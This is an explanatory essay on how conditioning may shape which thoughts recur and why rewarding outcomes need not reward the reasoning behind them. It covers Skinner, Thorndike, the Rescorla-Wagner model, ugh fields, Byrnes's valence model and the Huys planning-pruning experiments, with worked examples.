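# Conditioning and Thought: How Feelings Shape Which Thoughts Recur, and Why Rewarding a Result Does Not Simply Reward the Thinking Behind It

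## What conditioning is and what it means to condition a thought

Conditioning is a basic form of learning in which people and other animals change how they react or behave because of the way events follow one another. Psychologists have studied it since the end of the nineteenth century, mostly by watching outward behaviour, such as cats opening latches and pigeons raising their heads for food. An old extension of the idea holds that thoughts follow the same rules as movements, so a thought that feels good tends to come back and one that feels bad tends to drop away. Psychologists call this felt goodness or badness valence. This extension is hard to test, and it leaves open whether a good result strengthens the thought itself or the way of thinking that led to it.

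### Two kinds of conditioning

In classical conditioning, one event comes to evoke a reaction such as fear or pleasure because it predicts another. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner gave the example of a visit to the dentist in a 1953 textbook, now online as the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Reflexes and Conditioned Reflexes* (2014). Pain repeatedly accompanies the waiting room, the chair and the sound of the drill, until the room and the drill evoke anxiety by themselves. The patient does not have to do anything for this to happen.

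In operant conditioning, the consequences of a learner's behaviour change how often it occurs. For example, someone who visits a friend and is served excellent drinks visits more often afterwards. In the laboratory, Skinner used a hungry pigeon. The experimenter chooses a line on a wall scale that the bird's head seldom reaches, and opens a food tray whenever the head rises above it. Within a minute or two, the head seldom drops below the line. It also starts to rise above higher lines, although the bird doesn't need to do this to get food.

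Both kinds of learning can fade through what psychologists call extinction. If the drill sounds repeatedly without pain, the anxiety shrinks. If nobody answers the telephone, the caller eventually stops ringing. Extinction differs from forgetting, which needs only time, because the drill has to sound or the caller has to ring with nothing following. Skinner mentions pigeons that still produced sizeable runs of a trained response six years after their last reward for it. They had had no chance in between to learn that the response no longer brought a reward.

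### Reinforcement and punishment

Reinforcement is a consequence that makes a behaviour more frequent. Positive reinforcement adds something, such as food, and negative reinforcement removes something unpleasant, such as a loud noise. Punishment is a consequence that makes a behaviour less frequent. People often say "negative reinforcement" when they mean punishment, which has the opposite effect. An alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom is an example of negative reinforcement. Crossing the room to turn it off ends the unpleasant noise, which makes the sleeper more likely to cross the room tomorrow.

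| | The consequence adds something | The consequence removes something |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The behaviour becomes more frequent | Positive reinforcement: food follows a raised head | Negative reinforcement: the alarm stops |
| The behaviour becomes less frequent | Punishment: a scolding follows a lie | Punishment: a parent takes away a toy |

Skinner defined punishment by the procedure (presenting something unpleasant or withdrawing something pleasant) and doubted that it worked well. Defining punishment by its effect keeps it parallel with reinforcement and has the advantage that a scolding that doesn't reduce lying does not count as punishment.

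### The law of effect

The principle behind operant conditioning is older than Skinner's work. Edward Thorndike put cats into boxes that they could leave only by working a latch, and found that they made the successful movement sooner and sooner over repeated trials. He drew the law of effect from such experiments and stated it in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). According to this law, if satisfaction accompanies or closely follows one of an animal's several responses to a situation, that response becomes more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur in it. Discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change.

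Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs by the animal's behaviour, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. Relief from pain was among his examples. Skinner was stricter, holding that the only way to know whether an event reinforces is to make it follow a behaviour and see whether that behaviour becomes more frequent. Asking people what reinforces them is unreliable because they often do not know. The popular claim that pleasant thoughts recur therefore does not follow from the definition of reinforcement. It depends on the further hypothesis that how a thought feels is a good guide to whether it will be reinforced, which is often plausible but could fail in a particular case.

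Thorndike added two conditions that matter for thinking: closeness in time and attention. He expected a cat to learn quickly if pushing a button opened the door after one second, but almost certainly never to form the habit if the door took five hundred seconds to open. He wrote that a shock ten or twenty seconds after an act does little or nothing to that act. Attention matters too, since a cat that happens to push the button with its nose while clawing at a gap learns less from its escape than a cat occupied with the button.

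The cat doesn't have to work anything out for this to happen. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, stresses that for both Thorndike and Skinner, the link between act and consequence selects behavior automatically, without the animal doing the selecting, much as natural selection shapes a species without a designer. Skinner extended the comparison to human invention, and held that a history of reinforcement might explain how someone solves a mathematical problem without any appeal to a creative mind.

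### Thinking as behaviour

Thorndike argued that the law of effect and a law about repetition together account for all learning, including reasoning, and that an inference has no special power to create a new connection. Skinner dropped the division between thought and behaviour altogether. "Thought is simply behavior", he wrote in 1957, and it may be "verbal or nonverbal, covert or overt" (excerpted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior*, 2026). Covert behaviour is too small in scale for other people to see. In an essay excerpted in the Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, he suggested that a covert response resembles the overt one and is probably just less intense.

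If thoughts can be conditioned, both classical and operant conditioning should apply to them, and Skinner's 1953 textbook gave an example of each. In the classical case, a dinner bell that has often come before food makes people think of food as well as making their mouths water. For the operant case, Skinner imagined someone who receives a strong reward for finding four-leaf clovers. The person then looks for them in more places and reaches by mistake for clovers with three leaves. Even when the person's eyes are closed, four-leaf clovers may "flash into his mind". The example is persuasive, but Skinner offered it as an illustration and gave no count of clover thoughts before and after the reward. He considered the thought of dinner a side effect of the bell and its history, and he saw no evidence that the thought caused the mouth to water.

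An observer can count how often a pigeon raises its head, but has to infer that a private thought occurred, that it felt pleasant, and that the pleasantness made it return. The evidence for these inferences is a stimulus such as a bell, a response such as saliva, and what the person reports. The thinker has more direct access to the thought but still reports it imperfectly, which Skinner traced to how children learn words. A parent can check "my tooth is broken" against the tooth and correct a child who gets it wrong. For "my tooth aches" the parent has to rely on outward signs, such as a hand held to the jaw, which do not always match the ache. Parents have even less to go on when they teach words for moods and half-formed thoughts. Skinner kept private events in the science as inferences and treated a person's report as evidence about the event, never as a substitute for it.

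The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked Skinner's book on language in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), and he meant his criticism to apply to behaviourist accounts of higher mental processes in general. Behaviourists also disagree among themselves. Rachlin argues in *Is talking to yourself thinking?* that if thinking is private behaviour, a consistent follower of Skinner has to identify it with tiny movements of the speech muscles, which is hard to accept. But the claim about pleasant and unpleasant thoughts requires only that consequences affect how often a thought occurs, whatever a thought is made of, so it does not depend on Skinner's full position.

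### How much a reward teaches

Thorndike's law ties the amount of learning to the size of the satisfaction. In 1972 two American psychologists, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, tied it to surprise instead. Their model concerns classical conditioning, and Yau and McNally (2023), in *The Rescorla-Wagner model, prediction error, and fear learning*, still rank it among the most influential accounts of that kind of learning. The online tutorial *Models of Learning* uses a simple version, which in words is:

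change in V = learning rate × (reward − expected reward)

V is the value of a cue, or how much reward the learner expects when the cue appears. The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single experience moves that expectation. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. *Blueprints of the Mind*, an explainer from the University of Basel, describes a fox that expects little from two rocks. It turns one over and finds a mouse, which is much better than it expected, so the prediction error is positive.

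Suppose a cue starts with a value of 0, the learning rate is 0.3, and a reward of 1 follows the cue every time.

| Trial | Expected reward | Prediction error | Change in V | New V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

Each trial closes three tenths of the remaining gap, so the steps keep getting smaller. By the tenth trial V is about 0.97. Once V is 1, the reward is fully expected, the prediction error is 0, and V stops changing. The reward is still needed to keep V at 1. If it stops, the error becomes negative and V starts to fall, which is how the model represents extinction.

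The original equation has more parts. Technology Networks' *Robert Rescorla a Legacy to Learning* explains that it splits the learning rate into two numbers, one for how noticeable the cue is and one for how noticeable the outcome is, and replaces the expectation from a single cue with the total from all the cues present. Navarro's *RW1972* writes out this sum formally. Suppose a bell already predicts food perfectly, with a value of 1, and a light is then added. Food follows the pair every time. The total expectation is 1 + 0 and the reward is 1, so the error is 0 and the light gains no value. Psychologists call this blocking. It shows that being present when a reward arrives is not enough for a cue to gain value.

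This differs considerably from Thorndike's account. As the psychologist Eliot Hearst points out, Thorndike's animals came to "feel like" making one response in one situation and another elsewhere, without coming to expect anything. The tutorial applies the rule to choosing between slot machines as well as to cues, but nobody can measure V for a thought, so applying the rule to thinking means using its logic more than its measurements.

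### Two kinds of learning in one thought

Someone who gets a large unexpected tax bill one year and a penalty the next can come to dread the mere thought of the tax form, because the form has repeatedly come before a nasty shock. This is classical conditioning, as in the dentist example. The same arithmetic applies if a bad outcome counts as a reward of −1, so three shocks take the value of the thought to −0.66.

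Operant conditioning comes next. The form comes to mind with the dread, and the person starts thinking about lunch. The dread eases, and this relief negatively reinforces turning away because it is the removal of something unpleasant. Skinner described much the same pattern in how people talk. They change the subject to escape a painful topic, and the escape keeps the habit strong. Psychologists call this account, which combines learned fear with rewarded escape, two-factor theory.

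In this example, dread follows the thought of the form and may make that thought less frequent, which would be punishment. Relief follows the switch to thinking about lunch and makes that switch more frequent. An envelope on the kitchen table can still remind the person of the form every morning, but with practice they dismiss the thought faster.

Turning away also keeps the dread from fading. A calm hour spent on the form would give a prediction error of 0 − (−0.66) = 0.66 and raise the value to about −0.46, and a few more such hours would remove most of what remained. But someone who drops the thought within seconds never has the calm encounters that extinction requires.

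### What a reward might strengthen

Suppose the taxpayer finally opens the form, decides that the desk in the spare bedroom counts as a business expense, and some weeks later receives a refund. The pleasure of the refund might reinforce that particular thought, so that "the desk counts" comes to mind more readily next year. It might reinforce similar thoughts, so that the chair and the lamp now seem to count as well. Or it might reinforce the generative process, meaning the way of thinking that produced the thought. The refund would be the same whether the taxpayer had looked up the rule, guessed, or simply wanted the desk to count.

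In learning theory, a response class is the set of behaviours that become more or less frequent together when one of them is reinforced. The pigeon never raises its head in exactly the same way twice, but the food makes raising it past a certain height more frequent. How much variety remains within such a class is still in dispute. *Variability, stability, and the law of effect* (2026) reports that some investigations find that reward reduces the variants of a behaviour, while others find that even the dominant variants rise and fall in frequency. The experimenter knows what earned the pigeon food because he chose the line on the wall, but nobody set such a criterion for the taxpayer, whose thought about the desk fits both "answers that favour me" and "answers I have checked".

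Skinner saw part of this difficulty. He wrote that a solution does not guarantee that any problem-solving took place, since the key to a locked drawer may simply turn up. Once an answer has worked, it will recur in similar circumstances because it has been reinforced, even if the person doesn't repeat whatever first led to it. He also argued that indecision is unpleasant, so anything that ends it is reinforced, and a hasty choice ends it as well as a careful one does. The benefits of looking a situation over properly tend to come late, and it is hard to see that the looking produced them. He thought this was why communities have to teach children to "stop and think", using rewards that the situation does not provide.

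Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier event or process deserves credit or blame for a result. Thorndike's two conditions, closeness and attention, work fairly well for a cat learning to open a latch. They help less with a taxpayer whose refund comes weeks after the thinking, and who may not remember how they reached the answer (Skinner remarks that mathematicians often cannot describe how they solved a problem). The refund is outcome feedback, information about how well a result turned out. An accountant who checked the working and told the taxpayer whether they had looked up the right rule would be giving process feedback, information about how well someone chose the steps.

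## Pleasant intentions and avoided tasks

The taxpayer who dreads the form drops a thought because it feels bad. A person can also return to a thought for years because it feels good, without ever doing what the thought is about.

### Learning Swahili

In 2011, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave the example of hearing someone speak Swahili and thinking that he should learn it. The thought turns into a daydream in which his friends refuse to believe he is fluent, a Kenyan walks past, and the two chat while his friends look on in awe. The daydream is pleasant and starts at once, so reinforcement should make both the thought of Swahili and the intention to learn it come back.

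Studying is another matter. It means long evenings with a grammar book, and chances to show off a rare language almost never come up. Alexander also never gets to decide about Swahili as a whole. He decides each evening whether to study for an hour, and one hour makes next to no difference to whether he will ever chat with a Kenyan, although it will certainly be dull. So he puts it off, and ends up with a firm intention and no Swahili. (He writes that studying is "negatively reinforced", but by the standard definitions he means punished.)

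Alexander concludes that consequences act separately on a thought and on the deed it describes. People have to learn the connection between intending to study and studying. However, "punished" doesn't quite fit his case, because a consequence can only follow something a person has done, and he had never opened a Swahili grammar. His reluctance must have come from dull evenings with other textbooks, or from imagining how dull this one would be.

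Later he notices that he still knows no Swahili and feels stupid. Alexander suggests that this feeling punishes the earlier intention to learn it. When he next thinks of learning Mongolian, the idea resembles the one that made him feel stupid, so he avoids it. This is useful if it stops him from making idle plans, but too much of it would put him off anything difficult, including things he could have managed.

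The delay is a problem for this account because Thorndike's rule requires closeness in time, so shame in June should have little effect on an intention formed in January. Perhaps the person recalls the intention when he feels ashamed. In that case the shame might punish remembering old intentions more than forming new ones, and he could take up Mongolian as readily as before. Alexander's example doesn't show whether this happens, though psychologists have studied how losses make people abandon plans in simpler tasks.

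### Ugh fields

In April 2010, Roko Mijic described the unpleasant counterpart, which he called an "ugh field", in a post on the rationality forum LessWrong. At first, a person feels bad only about real consequences, such as a fine for an unanswered letter. Then they start to feel bad when planning to deal with letters, and eventually when a letter merely comes to mind. They turn to television or the internet instead, and the letter goes unanswered until a bigger fine arrives.

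Mijic's suggested mechanism is temporal difference learning, a rule in which the value of each moment moves towards the value of the moment after it. The effect of a bad outcome therefore moves back one step at a time. Suppose a person thinks of a letter, opens it and finds a fine, which counts as −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the values after each letter are:

| Letter | Value of the thought | Value of opening the letter |
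| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −0.50 | −0.88 |
| 4 | −0.69 | −0.94 |

The first fine does not change the value of the thought, because opening letters had no bad value yet when the thought occurred. By the fourth letter, the thought alone is more than two thirds as bad as the fine. Mijic's main worry was that the flinch comes before any deliberate thinking, so the person never weighs whether to open the letter.

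Many readers recognised themselves in the post. One described avoiding a single email, and then the whole inbox, because other messages had gone unanswered in the meantime. Another had come to dread a website for sending out press releases. After the company redesigned the site to be easy to use, he made several painless submissions but still flinched, although a little less than before, which is roughly what slow extinction would look like. But these readers were describing their own lives after reading a persuasive theory, and nobody measured how often the avoided thoughts came to mind.

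### Yum and yuck

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that teaches reasoning skills in workshops, calls quick reactions of this kind "yum" and "yuck". CFAR's *Taste & Shaping* compares two envelopes on a desk. One holds a $40 parking ticket that rises to $150 if the owner does nothing for sixty days. The other holds a $110 paycheck that expires in sixty days. Dealing with either envelope in time leaves the owner $110 better off than ignoring it, yet many people open the paycheck eagerly and keep moving the ticket to another pile, with a small "ow!" each time they see it. CFAR suggests thinking of the $150 as already lost and the ticket envelope as a $110 rebate.

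The handbook also describes a junior executive who calls himself stupid whenever he notices a mistake. He may have made the mistake hours earlier, so the scolding mostly punishes the noticing, which has just happened. He may learn to overlook his mistakes without making any fewer. In another example, a student puts a jellybean at the end of each paragraph of her reading. The sweet rewards her for reaching the end, whether or not she has understood the paragraph.

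CFAR's explanation relies on delay. It says that doubling both the size of a reward and the wait for it reduces the reward's effect, and calls this hyperbolic discounting. The usual formula for hyperbolic discounting implies the opposite:

value = size / (1 + k × delay)

Here k is how steeply a person discounts delay. With k = 1, a reward of 1 after a delay of 1 is worth 0.50, and a reward of 2 after a delay of 2 is worth 0.67. But the formula describes how people choose between rewards, not how well a late reward trains a behaviour, so the advice to reward promptly may still be sound. CFAR acknowledges that although conditioning itself is well researched, the framework it builds on conditioning has strong anecdotal support but no formal research.

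### Why people still see lions

If unpleasantness teaches people not to look at a parking ticket, it is odd that it doesn't teach them to stop seeing other unpleasant things. Alexander discusses this puzzle in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning is the computational theory of learning from reward. If someone travels to lion country and a lion mauls them, it is useful for them to make fewer plans like that afterwards. But if the unpleasantness of seeing a lion and running away punished the perception, people would gradually stop recognising lions and eventually be eaten. Alexander infers that vision doesn't learn from pleasure and pain in the way that planning does.

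Many cases fall in between. A person who glimpses a yellowish blob has to turn their head to find out whether it is a lion, and punishment can discourage that movement. Opening a budgeting program to check on overdue taxes is similar. Alexander guesses that the brain handles a task as new as taxes partly in circuits that reward can shape and partly in circuits that it can't. The reinforceable share can't be 100 per cent, or people could train themselves to believe that they had paid. But he thinks someone could learn not to check even if the share were only 5 per cent.

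Alexander applies the same idea to motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what is comfortable. Someone who wants to know whether their party's policy worked has to decide which sources to read, how much attention to give each one and whether to make excuses for a bad result. A little discomfort at each decision could bias the conclusion, even if the person reads every source correctly. Alexander presents the idea about brain circuits as speculation.

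Several readers thought the puzzle rested on a mistake, and Alexander published their replies in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. A commenter called Fox pointed out that reinforcement learning compares the actions available in the learner's current situation. Once there is a lion, running away is better than not running away, even though both are worse than a day without lions. Another commenter, Phil, made a similar point about total reward. If spotting a lion has a reward of -10 and being eaten has a reward of -1,000, a learner that adds up all its rewards will keep spotting lions, so vision would need no special protection.

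Alexander replied with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day and never sells. A green arrow pointing up feels good and a red arrow pointing down feels bad. Unlike in the lion example, no later event punishes misreading the arrow, yet the investor doesn't start to see green arrows on bad days. This is a good answer to Phil, but it doesn't prove that the brain keeps vision separate from reward. Alexander concedes that reward may shape vision only at the level of broad principles, so that nobody could learn to misread the arrow without damaging the rest of their sight.

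Another commenter proposed that attention to what is in view has its own reward signal, in which frightening or exciting things count as good. Noticing a lion would then be rewarding in itself, while opening an email would depend on the ordinary signal for how well life is going. This would explain why people notice the lion but avoid the inbox. The commenter called this a tentative reading of the neuroscience.

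Fox also suggested, more simply, that people leave tax letters unopened because the pain of opening one outweighs what they expect to gain. In this account, the learning works properly but the reward signal is bad. Fox compared this with an office where managers can't easily tell the employee who reports a problem from the one who caused it. Until they can, it makes some sense to penalise both, but employees will then stop reporting problems. This is a failure of credit assignment, as when CFAR's junior executive blames his noticing for his mistake.

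KJZ, who works on machine learning, thought that how quickly consequences follow mattered most. A sore foot changes how someone walks within a few steps, but a tax authority may take years to collect, and a wrong opinion about national policy may never harm the person who holds it. This explanation fits the examples at least as well as Alexander's reinforceable circuits do, and it assumes less about the brain.

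The commenter XPYM preferred an evolutionary explanation, in which people who sincerely believe their own side are more convincing. Alexander replied that this explains why self-deception might be useful but not how it works. Humans have only about 20,000 genes, most of them for basic jobs in the body, so he distrusts any theory that needs many new instructions for the brain. The brain already uses ordinary reinforcement, and if that also affects belief to some extent, evolution doesn't have to add much.

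### Byrnes's model of how thoughts survive

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who models how the brain learns, gives a more detailed mechanism in *Valence series 1. Introduction*. In his model, a part of the brain he calls the thought generator proposes a thought, such as "I could open the window." Other parts use past rewards and present needs to assess whether it is a good idea, and their assessments are combined into one signal. If the signal is positive, the thought stays active and gets stronger, and the person may stand up and open the window. If it is negative, the thought is dropped and the generator proposes another, partly at random. Byrnes compares this process to a bacterium that swims straight on while things are going well and otherwise tumbles off in a random direction. Over time, thoughts that keep getting a negative signal stop coming up.

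Byrnes calls the signal valence, by which he means how strongly a thought attracts or repels, not how pleasant it feels. "Appeal" is a closer everyday word. Someone who is cold goes upstairs for a sweater, even though climbing stairs is no fun, because they are thinking about getting the sweater. Appeal belongs to thoughts rather than activities, so going to the gym can be more appealing when a person thinks of keeping a New Year's resolution than when they think of the noise and the smell.

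Byrnes says it should feel almost like a tautology that people do things exactly when the thought of them has positive valence. This makes the model hard to test from behaviour alone. If someone does a chore they claim to hate, the model implies that some part of the thought appealed to them, perhaps the idea of getting it over with. Skinner's definition of reinforcement also risks circularity, and the remedy in both cases is to measure the cause separately from the effect. One candidate measure is dopamine, a brain chemical that researchers link to reward. But a commenter on *Valence series 1. Introduction* who had spent a career researching dopamine and found the model convincing wrote that the evidence doesn't firmly establish that dopamine carries the valence signal.

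Byrnes answers the puzzle of the lion in a later part of the series, *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), by separating learning what to expect from learning what to do. Expectations change when the senses contradict them, whatever the person wanted. Someone who opens an empty wallet learns that it is empty, and doesn't keep opening it in the hope of finding cash.

But people also choose where to look. Byrnes imagines wanting to believe that socialists are violent. He can't simply decide to believe it, but he can search for news about violent socialists, read the top fifty stories and avoid thinking about how he picked them. His expectations then adjust correctly to a biased sample. His wish shapes his belief through his choice of evidence, much as in Alexander's example of turning the head.

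The same mechanism affects brainstorming. Someone who wants to open a coconut keeps the ending "and then the coconut is open" in mind while trying out ways to get there. Byrnes assumes that the appeal of a thought is the sum of the appeals of its parts, so the attractive ending makes every half-formed idea more attractive and the person keeps going. An engineer trying to think of ways a new widget might fail has an unpleasant ending in mind. If "and then the widget fails" contributes −3 and a clever idea about a weak hinge contributes +1, the total is −2 and the engineer drops the thought, gives up early, and concludes that the widget is fine. This would explain why companies often give the job of finding flaws to a separate team that wants to find them. The numbers are only an illustration, and one reader saw no reason why appeals should add up. Byrnes's examples are the same in the copy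 of *Valence & Beliefs* online in August 2026.

The model also implies that people tend to be more honest with themselves when mistakes would soon hurt them. Few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they would soon get wet. People rarely get such direct correction about politics. Byrnes thinks people can counteract the bias by making it less painful to be wrong and by taking pride in looking for flaws in their own plans.

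Worry is the most obvious counterexample. A parent whose child is late home has a series of unappealing thoughts, first of an injury, then an arrest, then a murder. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention, which works like an itch. Each bad thought drops out, but anxiety restricts the next one to the same subject. The commenter StartAtTheEnd objected that minds are mainly built to prevent harm, so rumination belongs at the centre of the model instead of among its exceptions. If unwelcome thoughts are as common as this commenter believes, the model needs a way to identify beforehand which thoughts involve involuntary attention. Otherwise lack of appeal can explain any thought that drops out and anxiety can explain any that persists, so no observation would count against the model.

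Charlie Steiner, another commenter, doubted that the bias is inevitable. He argued that it arises only if the brain assesses "the widget fails" in the same way whatever the task, and that a more flexible thinker, perhaps an artificial one, could treat the thought as bad news when planning and as a success when looking for flaws. Byrnes replied that the two activities probably can't be cleanly separated, because people often do both at once and have to divide their time between them. He thought learned habits of self-criticism would handle the mixture better than a built-in switch, but said his confidence was low.

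Other researchers explain the same biases without making reward the main cause. Simon and Read, in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, argue that the mind settles on whichever set of beliefs and feelings fits together best. This usually works well, but a belief that is wrong or given too much weight can shift the others to fit it. On their account, the engineer trusts the widget because trust fits everything else the engineer believes about it, not because doubt was unpleasant. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, starts from models in which people update their beliefs according to the evidence, and adds a calculation of how much a belief is worth to the person who holds it.

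The size of the effect is also uncertain. Seth Herd, who worked on a research programme about bias in intelligence analysis, argues in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026) that experiments understate confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as supporting what one already believes, because the bias compounds over several stages of thinking. For instance, if each of five stages gave the preferred answer 10 per cent more weight, its total weight would rise by about 61 per cent (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). This calculation assumes that the stages multiply, but people can also catch earlier errors at a later stage.

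### When imagining success helps

Alexander's readers noticed a problem with his Swahili argument early on. Thinking about food makes people want to eat, and in a popular motivational technique, people picture a clean desk until they feel like tidying it. If pleasant thoughts only reinforced themselves, picturing the desk would lead to more picturing and no tidying.

One reader guessed that the difference was timing, since a person can start on the desk straight away but can't become fluent in Swahili that afternoon. Another pointed out that Alexander's daydream was about speaking the language and included little about learning it. Byrnes's sweater example suggests a way to combine these replies. Imagining a reward may help when the same thought includes the next action, as in "I'm going upstairs to get the sweater". The daydream about the Kenyan doesn't include studying, so its appeal wouldn't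 carry over to opening a grammar book. This is a plausible way to repair the Swahili argument, but it is only a prediction.

Studies of positive fantasies come closer to a test. In 1991 the psychologists Gabriele Oettingen and Thomas Wadden followed 25 obese women through a weight-loss programme. At the start they measured how strongly each woman expected to reach her goal and how positive her daydreams about her weight were. Women with more optimistic expectations lost more weight, but those with more positive daydreams lost less. This fits Alexander's example well, although the sample was small. The researchers also didn't assign the daydreams, so something else about the women may explain the difference.

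Heather Kappes and Oettingen dealt with that problem in 2011 by telling people what to imagine in four experiments. Those who pictured an ideal future had less energy afterwards, on physiological and behavioural measures, than those who questioned the ideal future or had negative or neutral fantasies. The result supports the claim that a pleasant daydream can reduce effort. But the researchers argue that the daydream saps energy, while Alexander argues that the daydream and the work have separate consequences. To test his explanation, someone would also have to count how often the daydream came back and check whether its pleasantness made it return more often.

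## How past losses and rewards steer a person's planning

Thoughts are hard to observe, and nobody has counted, for example, how often a taxpayer thinks of an unopened form or how quickly the thought goes away. A puzzle with a known best answer partly solves this problem, because researchers can work out from a person's moves which possibilities the person failed to think through. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, built such a puzzle to find out whether people stop thinking about a plan as soon as it leads to a large loss.

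### Six boxes and a large loss

The puzzle has six boxes on a screen. From each box a player can move to two others, and every move wins or loses a fixed amount: a gain of 140 pence, a gain of 20, a loss of 20 or a large loss. The large loss was 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the volunteer.

The volunteers practised until they knew the map, then learned what each move paid. In each round they started in a random box, made between two and eight moves, and tried to earn as much as they could over the whole round. The number of possible routes rose from four with two moves to 256 with eight. In half the rounds, they had to enter their last two to four moves in one go, without seeing the result of each, so they had to work out the route in their heads.

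Suppose a player in the 70-pence group starts in box 3 and has three moves. There are eight possible routes, and two of them matter here:

| Route | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box 3 → 4 → 2 → 3 | −20 | +20 | −20 | −20 |
| Box 3 → 6 → 1 → 2 | −70 | −20 | +140 | +50 |

The better route begins with the large loss. A player who stops thinking at the loss never considers the later gain of 140, so the route looks like a loss of 70. They take the other one and finish 70 pence worse off. Stopping does save effort, because half of the eight routes begin with this loss and the player can skip them. The possible routes branch like a tree, so Huys and colleagues call this shortcut pruning.

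Pruning costs nothing in the 140-pence group, because both routes total −20 pence. The researchers designed the puzzle so that this group always had an equally good route without a large loss. When the large loss is 100 pence, the route through it totals +20 pence, so a player who prunes it ends up 40 pence worse off.

In this three-move puzzle, players in the 70-pence group accepted the loss and collected the gain. But when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move puzzle, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain that followed.

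### Stopping at a loss or just disliking it

A player might avoid a large loss without stopping their planning early, perhaps because losses feel worse than equal gains feel good, which economists call loss aversion. For example, a route's three moves might bring −20, −100 and +140, for a total of +20. A player who stops planning at the large loss values the route at −120. A player who considers all three moves, but feels the loss of 100 as if it were 240, also values it at −120.

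Other routes can separate the two explanations. If the last move paid 400 instead of 140, the loss-averse player would start to like the route (−20 − 240 + 400 = +140), while the player who stops would still count it as −120. A large loss on the last move also helps, because the player has no later moves to ignore.

Huys and colleagues wrote the rival explanations as formulas and compared how well each one predicted the players' moves, with a penalty for every extra adjustable number. In the simplest formula, players look all the way to the end of every route. It favoured the move that the player actually made 77 per cent of the time. The pruning formula includes one chance of stopping after a large loss (s) and another chance of stopping after any other move (g). Whatever lies beyond the stopping point counts as 0. For the route through the 70-pence loss, this gives:

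value = −70 + (1 − s) × (−20 + (1 − g) × 140)

Suppose both chances are 0.2. The route is worth about +4 and the alternative about −17, so the player accepts the loss. If s rises to 0.6, the route's value falls to about −33 and the player avoids it.

A formula with separate chances of stopping after a large loss and after other moves fitted the players' moves much better than one with a single chance. Of the 46 volunteers, 40 were more likely to stop after a large loss. When the formula could weigh each gain and loss freely, players were also loss-averse, treating a large loss as about 1.4 times as strong as an equal gain. The evidence for extra stopping remained in this version, so loss aversion didn't explain it away.

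In *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022) estimated that healthy people in two later groups stopped at a large loss about 60% of the time, slightly more often than the 2012 volunteers.

### Why the researchers call it Pavlovian

Pavlovian conditioning is another name for classical conditioning. Huys and colleagues call a reaction Pavlovian if an event evokes it whether or not the reaction does any good. Their example is a pigeon that pecks at a light because the light predicts food, and keeps pecking even when the experimenter withholds the food every time it pecks. They argue that a large loss, even an imagined one, stops a line of thought in the same reflexive way.

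The three sizes of loss tested this idea. The estimated chance of stopping after a large loss didn't differ between the groups, so the 70-pence group gave up the most money by pruning. If players pruned because it earned them more money, that group should have pruned least. The 140-pence group avoided large losses more often, but the formula reproduced this with the same chance of stopping, because a loss of 140 pence is already worse.

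This evidence is weaker than it may sound. Each group had only 15 or 16 people, and the researchers analysed 24 rounds from each person, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference between groups. The screen also marked the large loss with the same two minus signs in every group, so players who reacted to the symbol would have reacted alike whatever the amount. The session lasted an hour and a half, which gave players little time to learn that a habit of thought was losing them money.

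The experiment also didn't train anyone to prune, and the players seem to have had the tendency already. So the result supports one step of Byrnes's model, in which a bad enough thought ends the current line of thinking. It doesn't test his further claim that thoughts that repeatedly end this way stop coming up.

### The pull of a box that used to pay

The same players showed the opposite reaction too. A move from box 6 to box 1 costs 20 pence, but the next move can then earn 140. With two or more moves left, players sensibly went to box 1 more than 90 per cent of the time. With only one move left, they could not collect the 140, so the right choice was box 3, which pays 20. Players still went to box 1 in about 40 per cent of these cases, which left them 40 pence worse off each time.

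The pruning formula didn't predict this mistake, so Huys and colleagues added a separate value for each box, based on what had usually followed it and updated by prediction errors. This value didn't depend on how many moves were left, so box 1 stayed attractive even when going there couldn't bring a gain. The extended formula predicted the player's actual move 91 per cent of the time and outperformed all the alternatives.

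### What later studies found

In *The Neural Basis of Aversive Pavlovian Guidance during Planning*, Lally, Huys and colleagues (2017) looked for the brain areas involved. They found that players again pruned after large losses, and that two neighbouring parts of the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, were active when they did. One of these parts tends to be overactive in depression.

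In the 2012 study, healthy volunteers who reported a greater number of mild symptoms of low mood were more likely to stop after a large loss, but no more likely to stop elsewhere. The researchers had also expected a link with neuroticism, a personality trait that raises the risk of depression, but didn't find one.

They had predicted the link with low mood from a theory that Dayan and Huys published in 2008, which holds that the brain chemical serotonin restrains both actions and thoughts when punishment is likely. On this theory, people prone to depression depend heavily on this restraint and prune a lot. During a depressive episode, their serotonin falls and they prune too little, so they follow unpleasant possibilities further and come to see the world as worse than it is.

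In a 2022 study, Faulkner and colleagues tested the second half of this theory with 30 depressed people, none of whom had taken antidepressants in the past month, and 31 healthy people. Both groups pruned after large losses to about the same extent. The results were nearly four times as likely if the groups were the same as if they differed, which is moderate evidence for no difference. Among the depressed participants, those with worse symptoms pruned neither more nor less. A 2015 study by Huys and colleagues hadn't found a link between pruning and mood either, so the link now looks doubtful. But the depression in the 2022 sample was mostly mild to moderate, and severe depression could still be different.

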